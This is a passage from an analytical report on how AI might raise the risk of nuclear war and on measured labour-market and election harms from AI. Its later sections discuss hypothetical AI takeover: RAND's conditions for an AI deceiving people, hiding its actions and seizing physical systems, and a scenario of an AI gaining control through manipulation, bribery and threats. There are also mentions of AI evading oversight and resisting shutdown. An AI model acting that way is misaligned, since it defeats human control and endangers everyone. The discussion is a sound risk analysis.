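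India's four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, which followed a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, offers some evidence of how well AI can locate enemy weapons. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said the Indian army fed AI 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements and achieved 94% accuracy, ThePrint reports. According to The Defense Post's *AI Gives India 94% Precision Edge in Operation Sindoor*, he said the system could work out where "a gun or missile unit" would be on the border. The figure is the army's own and concerns forces near the border, not a hidden nuclear arsenal. Finding 94% of an enemy's guns would be a great advantage in a battle, but a country that missed 6% of its enemy's nuclear missiles could lose several cities.

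A country would need to be almost certain where its rival's nuclear weapons were before trying to destroy them, but worry alone could lead the rival to react dangerously. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president probably would not, but Chinese leaders might fear that he would. Geist and Lohn therefore think that a tracking system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works.

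Fear of this kind may already have affected Russia's plans. Geist and Lohn think Russia invested again in large silo missiles, which it might have to launch during an attack to avoid losing them, partly because it had doubts about its mobile missiles. Russia also worried about American missile defences, so AI was at most one cause. A country that fears for its forces is more likely to put them on higher alert than to start a war immediately, and higher alert makes every false alarm more dangerous.

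### Attacks on shared satellites and networks

A country can also threaten its enemy's nuclear forces unintentionally by attacking satellites or networks that those forces share with conventional forces. Schneider's network analysis describes this entanglement. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls strikes on such systems "incidental attacks" when they are meant only to win a conventional war. He thinks the danger is growing because weapons can reach more of these systems, armed forces plan to attack them, and the United States now relies more on shared equipment and keeps fewer backups.

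The familiar danger is that such strikes look like the start of a nuclear attack. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes another danger. The country under attack may conclude that it has little time left to limit the damage from a nuclear war, for example by destroying enemy missiles while it can still see them.

Caitlin Talmadge made a related argument in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), which the Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the most important works on the subject. She argued that an American campaign against China's conventional forces could also damage its nuclear forces, and that Chinese leaders might take a very pessimistic view of American intentions during a war.

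This problem predates AI, but AI lets armed forces attack far more targets in less time. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the American military used the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications and suggests targets and weapons. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets among those struck in the first 38 days. The Al Habtoor Research Centre (2026) reports that the opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

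Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war could not show whether such a campaign would provoke nuclear use. A nuclear-armed government whose leader was killed and whose command posts were destroyed on this scale would have much more reason to believe that its nuclear forces were next. Faster targeting also leaves less time to check whether a communications site serves nuclear forces. Klare reports that officials attributed the Minab school strike mainly to human error, because their maps did not show that a former military building had become a school. A similar gap could put a nuclear command post on a list of ordinary targets.

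Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) calls the fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, their most dangerous crisis in a quarter of a century. India struck Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's army headquarters, and both sides used drones to probe air defences. Attacks on air defences can look like preparation for a larger attack. But neither military reacted with extreme alarm to hundreds of drones over four nights, and a ceasefire followed.

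This is evidence against the idea that any military AI near nuclear forces quickly leads to disaster. A Carnegie Endowment article (2025) goes further, arguing that air power and precise long-range weapons have created more room to fight below the nuclear threshold. If both governments believe this, they may take larger risks next time, even though one successful ceasefire does not show where that threshold is.

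South Asian Voices (2026) warns that a single false reading could trigger retaliation within seconds in more automated forces. That would require a state to let its systems strike back without approval. India says it used an autonomous air defence system in 2025, but shooting down incoming drones is very different from attacking another country in response to an alert.

### Manoeuvring weapons and shorter warning

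Hypersonic gliders such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27 shorten the warning time by manoeuvring rather than by flying much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. Singer argues that AI helps them make the rapid adjustments this requires, and he worries about how leaders think with only a few minutes to decide. People tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days, but leaders had time to reject them.

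The satellites that could still detect a glider's launch might become targets. Acton expects that if the United States used conventional gliders, Russia would watch for them with its nuclear warning satellites, which would give Washington an ordinary military reason to attack those satellites.

Warning can be very short even without AI or a glider. Rana Sanaullah, a Pakistani government adviser, said the country's military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos cruise missile aimed at Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead, according to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* calls this figure unverified, and Pakistan had an interest in making India's attack look reckless. But the countries are neighbours, so very short flight times are realistic. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests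 leaders may wait when they have no time to find out what is coming. They would find waiting harder if they thought the missile could destroy their ability to retaliate.

Singer therefore seems right about the danger of gliders but overstates AI's role in it. Limits on missiles would help whether or not the missiles used AI.

### Fear of losing the AI race

Singer's broadest argument is that governments think of AI, unlike nuclear arsenals, as a race with one winner. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against an American arsenal of 3,700. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a permanent lead in AI might not accept being that far behind.

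*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to war. AGI is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If leaders believe that the first country to build it could dominate all others, they have a reason to attack a rival before it succeeds. That reason is stronger if the rival cannot convincingly promise not to use its advantage.

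The argument holds only if leaders fear losing the race more than nuclear retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. A country with a secure second strike could still threaten terrible damage, so the fear of domination partly depends on whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles, or disable the networks that command them. Leaders could also misjudge this, and Horowitz emphasises that beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries will take.

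Governments have misjudged rivals badly before. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in long-range missiles. Singer argues that the supposed "bomber gap" and "missile gap" contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Governments can at least count ships and missiles. They can also estimate the size of a rival's data centres, but they would find it much harder to tell how well the rival's AI would perform in a war.

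Uncertainty can make leaders cautious as well as aggressive, since a government that cannot judge its opponent's strength may decide not to test it. The Cold War gaps led to more weapons and a dangerous crisis, but not to nuclear war. They are good evidence that an AI race could make relations more hostile, but weaker evidence that it would make one side attack.

### How AI could reduce the danger

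In 1961 American satellite photographs helped end fears of a "missile gap" by showing that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many people had believed. AI could help intelligence agencies make similar discoveries sooner, and Geist and Lohn suggest that it could make surprise attacks harder to prepare in secret. Countries that felt safer might then keep smaller arsenals.

Geist and Lohn say this hope depends on demanding conditions. Both sides would need similar intelligence, because the side with less would otherwise feel exposed. Both would also need peaceful intentions and good reasons to trust their systems. The same satellites and software that count missile launchers for a treaty could help an attacker find them, so knowing more about an opponent is reassuring only if it doesn't reveal where all the opponent's weapons are.

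Some workshop participants also had bolder ideas, such as an AI that would monitor an arms control treaty and rule on violations without human input. Geist and Lohn discuss letting an adversary see the algorithm that a country uses for advice on escalation, so that the adversary would know which actions to avoid. But the adversary could also use this knowledge to act just below the threshold for escalation or to look for ways to trick the system.

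More modest measures look easier. Acton recommends teaching officers and officials that an attack on a shared satellite may have a conventional purpose, and that their own attacks could look like the start of a nuclear war. A country can do this alone. He also suggests that a future US-Russian treaty could limit long-range gliders. Geist and Lohn propose agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike away from mobile launchers. Inspectors would have a much better chance of checking these limits than a ban on software.

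## How likely and how deadly would it be?

Every figure for the probability that AI will set off a nuclear war is somebody's judgment, because countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war and AI has never caused a war to turn nuclear. To estimate the number of deaths, researchers can at least model fires, soot and harvests.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can tell us

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) explains that the Second World War is a poor guide to the present. Japan did not know nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have made it surrender by threatening to use them. Since then, nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises.

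The long period without nuclear use is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict uncertain events, held a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Some of them used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose something has not happened in n years, and that each year carries the same independent chance of it. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the yearly chance could still be as high as about 3/n. For the 81 years since 1945, that gives:

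3 ÷ 81 ≈ 0.037, or about 3.7% a year.

At that rate, the chance of nuclear use within 20 years would be more than 50%. A rate close to zero also fits the record, so we can rule out very little from the record alone.

The forecasters also disagreed about what to count. The most common count was zero, because the tournament defined a nuclear catastrophe as one that killed more than 10% of humanity. Others counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that such choices could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. A forecaster who counts near misses, such as the false alarm of 1983, still has to guess how likely each one was to end in war.

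### What experts and forecasters estimated

The largest survey of nuclear specialists on this subject is Williams, Karger and colleagues' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), another Forecasting Research Institute study. The researchers asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters" (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. In a shorter survey, 401 members of the public gave a median of 10%.

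The specialists' estimate works out to about one chance in 400 a year if the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2045, and the superforecasters' to about one in 2,000. Both estimates cover nuclear war from any cause, with or without AI.

Earlier surveys asked about different events, so their results are hard to compare:

| Survey | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear use in combat by 2047 | 29% |
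| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% (nuclear experts), 4% (superforecasters) |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% (nuclear experts), 1% (superforecasters) |

No nuclear attack occurred in the ten years after the 2005 survey. This does not refute the experts, since a 20% chance of an attack means an 80% chance of none.

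The 2024 participants spent a median of nine hours on the two parts of the survey and explained their forecasts in writing. But few came from eastern Europe or East Asia, so Russian, Chinese and Korean views were barely represented. Superforecasters have mostly shown their skill on questions about the next one to six months, and nobody knows how well it carries over to forecasts 20 years ahead. I would still give their lower figure some extra weight, but not enough to disregard the specialists' figure.

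Answers also varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the specialists gave answers from 1% to 18.5%, and estimates for particular crises vary far more. In 2024, Kwong and colleagues held three workshops with nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Participants read about invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of every step from there to a nuclear attack on an American state.

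For one crisis with China, participants' estimates of the chance of an all-out nuclear war differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, an all-out war would be expected after about eleven seconds by one participant's estimate and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Kwong and colleagues think that differences between the very smallest estimates probably mean little, because both people effectively mean that war will not happen. But they see a real difference between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 billion.

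### How much of the risk comes from AI

Williams and colleagues asked about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on how to assess AI in nuclear command and control and would stop using high-risk models there. The median specialist thought this would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. The median absolute reductions were small, at 0.5 percentage points for specialists and 0.04 for superforecasters. The question is close to asking how much AI adds to the danger, which the study did not ask directly.

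These figures do not measure AI's whole contribution. The policy would exclude four nuclear-armed states and would not cover the AI that armed forces use to choose conventional targets. The participants also answered in the summer of 2024, well before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

The specialists thought wars and political crises mattered much more than most technical changes. The median specialist put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe and that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would triple it.

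The survey also included separate forecasts for inadvertent and accidental nuclear explosions. It called an explosion "inadvertent" if a country launched because it wrongly believed it was under attack, which this report calls launch by deception or error. The median specialist gave this a 1.3% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster 0.1%. For an accidental explosion, the figures were 1% and 0.05%. The median participant did not think such an accident would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, though some thought it would lower the risk by frightening governments into taking more care.

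The most direct estimate of AI's effect comes from Oliver Guest, in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*. Guest thought nuclear war over the next 30 years was around 30% more likely than it would be if AI had none of the effects he considered. He describes his numbers as subjective views without a formal model. He did most of the reading in early 2022 and made quick edits in May 2023.

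The 30% is a relative increase, which is easy to misread. If the risk without AI were 10% over 30 years, Guest's estimate would raise it to 13%, not to 40%. He divided the increase roughly as follows:

| How AI would raise the risk | Share of the increase | Percentage points added to a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening countries' ability to retaliate | 45% | 1.35 |
| Taking over launch decisions | 30% | 0.9 |
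| Giving leaders worse information | 20% | 0.6 |
| Autonomous conventional weapons | 5% | 0.15 |

None of these four involves an AI breaking in and firing the missiles. Guest considers hacking only as a way to disable weapons or to make a warning system show a false attack.

Guest assumed that nobody would build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a very large scale, so his estimate excludes the systems that worry many people most. He also counted only the ways AI could make war more likely. If AI reduced false alarms or gave leaders more time, the net increase would be smaller.

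Guest and the 2024 survey also differ on how much threats to a country's ability to retaliate matter. These threats make up almost half of the increase Guest estimates, while the median survey participant would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. Part of the gap may come from the other threats Guest included, such as cyberattacks and drones that find mobile missiles. His figure is best read as one informed person's guess from before the recent advances in AI, rather than as a research finding.

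In 2025, RAND researchers examined several ways AI might cause a major war and judged them unlikely to do so directly. They argued that leaders usually try to manage crises, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that human oversight limits the danger further. These are good reasons in most years, but they are less reassuring in a crisis when leaders who want to hold back believe that missiles are already on the way.

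### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the chance of a rare event is to break it into steps and multiply. An intruder who wanted to launch a missile would have to get past a series of obstacles, including isolated networks, codes and crews. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 10% chance of success, and that success at one has no effect on the others. These numbers are only an illustration. The chance of getting through all five is:

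0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

In practice the steps would probably affect each other. An AI that was good enough to get into an isolated network might also be good at deceiving the people who work there. Suppose the first success raises the chance of each later step to 50%:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00625, or about 0.6%.

The result is 625 times higher, although the first step is just as hard as before. So anyone who multiplies small probabilities to show that something cannot happen has to explain why the steps are independent.

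The calculation also covers only one attempt by one route. If there were 50 independent attempts, each with a 0.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 26%. Real attempts would not be independent, since a failed one might lead the defenders to fix the weakness. Other routes, such as a forged warning, add to the total risk, so the figure for intrusion is not an estimate of the chance of an AI-caused nuclear war in general.

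A very low estimate can also be wrong because the analysis behind it is flawed. Suppose an analyst calculates a probability of 1 in 100,000 but admits a 1% chance of having misunderstood the system, in which case the true probability would be 10%. The overall probability is then about 0.1%, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible misunderstanding. Outsiders know little about nuclear command systems, so a 1% chance of misunderstanding them seems modest.

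A launch by intrusion seems very unlikely, though I don't think the evidence supports a more exact estimate. Ruling it out would require showing that at least one of the steps cannot happen, and the public record shows only that the steps are hard. For the launch to be likely, almost every step would have to be easy. If there were five independent steps with equal chances of success, each would need a chance of about 87% for the whole chain to reach 50%. Nothing in the public record suggests that getting the codes or persuading the crews is anywhere near that easy.

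### How far a first launch would spread

Discussions of AI often mention "catastrophe" and "extinction" together, but a catastrophe kills or ruins the lives of very many people, while extinction leaves no survivors. Researchers use different thresholds for a catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* cites a proposal by Bostrom and Cirkovic to count any disaster that kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars in damage. In the 2022 tournament, the threshold was the death of at least 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, and a fall in the world's population below 5,000 counted as extinction.

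A single nuclear explosion might not kill enough people to reach even the lowest of these limits. Some participants in the 2024 survey thought it would take an extensive exchange aimed at major cities to kill 10 million people. The death toll would therefore depend heavily on what happened after the first launch.

Most participants in the workshops held by Kwong and colleagues were fairly optimistic that a nuclear war would stay limited. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that the war was more likely to stop after an adversary's first regional use of a nuclear weapon than to continue to American nuclear use, and least likely to end in an attack on an American state. But many of them expected the first use to be a test or demonstration, perhaps over the sea, which would leave both sides time to think.

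A war that AI helped to start might begin differently. If an intruder launched a few missiles, the country they hit would have to decide whether to believe that the launch was unauthorised. If a forged warning showed a large attack, a president might order a large attack in response, and the war would begin at close to full scale. Launch by deception could therefore be deadlier than launch by intrusion, and it could also be easier to bring about.

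### Blast, fire and famine

Explosions, fires and radiation would kill many people in the first days of a large nuclear war, and hunger might kill many more. In a 2022 study in the journal *Nature Food*, Xia and colleagues at Rutgers University modelled six possible wars. They estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly. Famine would then kill more than five billion, bringing the total to more than half of humanity, as Business Standard reported.

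The famine would follow from nuclear winter, a long period of cold and darkness caused by soot from burning cities. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, soot that rose above the weather would take years to come down. Meanwhile, it would absorb sunlight, the ground below would cool and harvests would fail. AlterNet's *US-Russia nuclear war could push five billion people into starvation* (2022) gives the study's estimate that global calorie production would fall by 90% around four years after a war between the US and Russia. A smaller war between India and Pakistan could lead to about two billion deaths from hunger.

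Researchers dispute several parts of this, including how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate. That depends on how many weapons explode, where, in what season, and how much there is to burn. Nobody has tested the models against a real nuclear war, and volcanic eruptions are only a rough substitute. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, while others thought a war between India and Pakistan might be enough. A few suspected that arms control campaigners had produced many of the most frightening results. One team replied that researchers might equally well have become campaigners because their results were frightening.

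The American National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress ordered, examined the effects in order, from the explosions and fires to the social and economic damage. It recommended more research and did not settle the argument. Salem (2025), in *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, reports that the National Academies urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

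Even if researchers agreed about the soot, they would still disagree about how many people would starve. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out that Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop completely and that people would adapt only a little. Rivers and colleagues (2024) assumed continued trade and rapid, large-scale adaptation, and found that the world might prevent many, potentially all, of the famine deaths. That would take a lot of cooperation between governments soon after a nuclear war. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found that even a smaller war would severely disrupt trade.

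The figure of five billion deaths is therefore an estimate only for the largest war the study considered, with heavy soot and very little help. A much lower toll is possible, but the lower estimates depend on governments behaving unusually well during a catastrophe. Even without a nuclear winter, a full-scale war would kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Would anyone survive?

Forecasters consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave nuclear extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.074%, and the median nuclear expert gave it 0.55%. Together with the same groups' figures for a nuclear catastrophe, these imply that roughly one such catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction by the superforecasters' estimates, and one in 15 by the experts'. The main reasons for optimism were that most of the explosions would probably be in the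 Northern Hemisphere and that some people live in places nobody would attack, such as remote Pacific islands.

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, but not of whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by examining three possible methods: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

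The hypothesis held for nuclear war. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. There are too many people, spread too widely, for the weapons to hit them all directly. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

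The study considered three ways AI might cause nuclear use: a government could give it a role in the decision, it could deceive the people who decide, or it could take control without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This conclusion is about extinction and could still be true if an AI caused a war that killed billions, but people sometimes cite it as if it were about launches.

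The findings on the other two methods were less reassuring. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the researchers could not rule out that an AI might combine several diseases and then hunt down the survivors. They thought a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but they were unsure what part AI would play in producing the gases.

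They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

1. It would have to adopt the goal of causing extinction.
2. It would have to control the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep working without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society collapsed.

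Vermeer thinks someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and says it is "not absurd" to think AI could one day kill everyone. According to the study, methods could also work together. Nuclear weapons could destroy the communities that a disease had missed, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. So the study's finding about nuclear weapons holds best for a nuclear war by itself.

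### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, objects that the RAND study addressed the wrong question. People who seize power rarely do it by killing everybody. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI could take control in a similar way, by showing that resistance was pointless, or by manipulating and paying people to help it. Once in control, it could cause extinction slowly and by any method, so it would not need one decisive weapon.

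The Observatory also doubts that researchers can list the methods available to something much more intelligent than they are. This is a fair criticism of any claim that AI could never cause extinction. It applies less to the narrower finding about nuclear weapons, which depends mostly on the size of the planet and the number of warheads. Even a highly intelligent AI would have only about 12,000 warheads unless it could get more built.

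The Rotterdam comparison also has a weakness, because the Dutch surrendered to a state that already had an army in their country and could threaten to bomb more cities. An AI would need a comparable way to enforce its demands, and explaining how it would get one is the hardest part of the argument. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, avoiding oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own, which is a reason not to expect this finding to stay true indefinitely.

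If the Observatory is right, an AI trying to take control would also be less likely to start a nuclear war. It would depend on power stations, data centres and the people who run them, at least until it had machines to replace them. A large nuclear war would destroy much of this, so the AI would have better reasons to threaten a launch than to carry one out.

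## What gradual social and economic harms have been measured?

People who would address AI's slower harms before the danger of nuclear war often say those harms are certain and already happening. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, lists lost jobs, biased output and concentrated power as "observable" risks and misaligned superintelligence as a "speculative" one. The paper gives the current impact on work as more than 300 million jobs at risk. But these are jobs that AI might take over or change, so the number describes a possible future impact.

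Gradual social harms are damage that AI does bit by bit to work, information, mental health, institutions or the distribution of power. Good evidence for one includes a measured change, a plausible way AI could have caused it, and a comparison with what would have happened without AI. The comparison is usually the hardest part. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after American interest rates began to rise and while companies were still adjusting to the end of the pandemic. Any of these three could explain a fall in hiring since then.

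### The missing office jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI. Irwin and Brown (2026) write in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from companies hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

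The 700,000 is a change in employment, but the 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment and a projected trend. The researchers extended the growth from 2005 to 2019 out to 2026, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with actual employment of about 31.9 million. If growth since the end of 2019 had been only about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than the old trend, for whatever reason, that would produce the whole gap.

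The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) adds that these industries started cutting jobs long before AI threatened widespread losses. Their output kept growing, which is consistent both with AI replacing workers and with companies having hired too many people.

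Chalfant reports in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* that RAISE US has funding from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic. It is hard to say which way this might bias the report, because AI companies could want their products to look either powerful or harmless.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed study of AI and work, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

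They found no mass job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, young people's employment in the exposed jobs is short by:

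1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19, or about 19%.

The shortfall in young workers' employment was 15% in July 2025. Most of it comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than losing more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable shortfall, which is evidence against explanations that would affect everyone in an occupation equally. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude models to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them do the work themselves.

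Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
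| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 (could be due to chance) |

Of the three, only education reduces the gap by much. If the pandemic damaged students' education and made graduates less attractive to employers, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

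Timing is another problem. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study that found job postings in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom. The boom cannot easily explain the other 17, because relative employment kept falling for more than three years after it had returned to its earlier level.

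The strongest doubt is how far the result applies outside ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. The firms in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. The 19% figure is therefore good evidence about those firms but is probably too high for the whole country.

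### Studies that find little effect

New graduates look for work in the summer, so a shortage of entry-level jobs should show up then. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used government survey data to examine unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. They found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This was still true when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

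This does not contradict the payroll study. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed, even if they miss out on a better career. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in jobs less exposed to AI made up for most of the losses.

Canadian data are harder to reconcile with the payroll study. Statistics Canada compared hiring in the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace them. If AI were the main reason for the decline, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs where it could more easily replace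 workers.

The Budget Lab at Yale studied the whole American workforce in 2025. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the share of people in jobs highly exposed to AI had barely changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab still saw no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These findings are strong evidence against mass displacement but weaker evidence about young workers, who make up too little of the workforce to change the total much.

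A study by the finance company Ramp found that firms expanded their workforce by 10.2% in the two years after adopting AI, Semafor's *Debatable* reports. However, firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI.

Economists at Anthropic asked people at 58 American companies what would have happened without AI. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring fewer people than they otherwise would. Only two had eliminated a job completely and dismissed someone as a result. All 58 were Anthropic customers, so they may not be typical, but their answers fit the payroll evidence that AI reduces hiring more than it causes layoffs.

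Nine of the companies had also cut back on contractors, many of them abroad. One financial firm dropped well over a hundred foreign data processors and developers. American employment figures do not count these people, so some of the clearest losses may be missing from the studies that get the most attention.

### Pay and time out of work

American employers blamed AI for 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of the total, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox*. This is weak evidence of what AI caused, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Critics call this "AI-washing", according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026).

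UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that people whom AI had probably displaced since 2025 searched for work about a month longer than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The survey had no question about whether AI was the reason, so Goldman Sachs inferred this from each person's occupation and industry and whether the employer had abolished the position. People laid off before 2023 who met the same criteria had no significant disadvantage, which makes the result more convincing.

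The extra delay was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and about three weeks for younger people. So young people seem to lose most from reduced hiring, but older workers have more trouble recovering from layoffs.

Evidence on pay is mixed. Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026) describes a study by the investment firm Apollo, which found that real wages since 2023 had grown 6.7 percentage points more slowly in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, but only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed. In job advertisements, the job site Indeed found that exposed jobs had instead gained a pay premium of 5.7%, or 2.4% after adjusting for job title and seniority. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found little difference in base pay.

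### Voting answers and political advertising

In October 2026 a test of seven chatbots, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, found that 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. NPR reported error rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the website.

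The test measured errors, which are only the first step towards harm. It did not show how many voters asked such questions, believed a wrong answer and failed to vote because of it. It also did not compare the chatbots with what people would otherwise have used, such as a search engine or a friend's advice.

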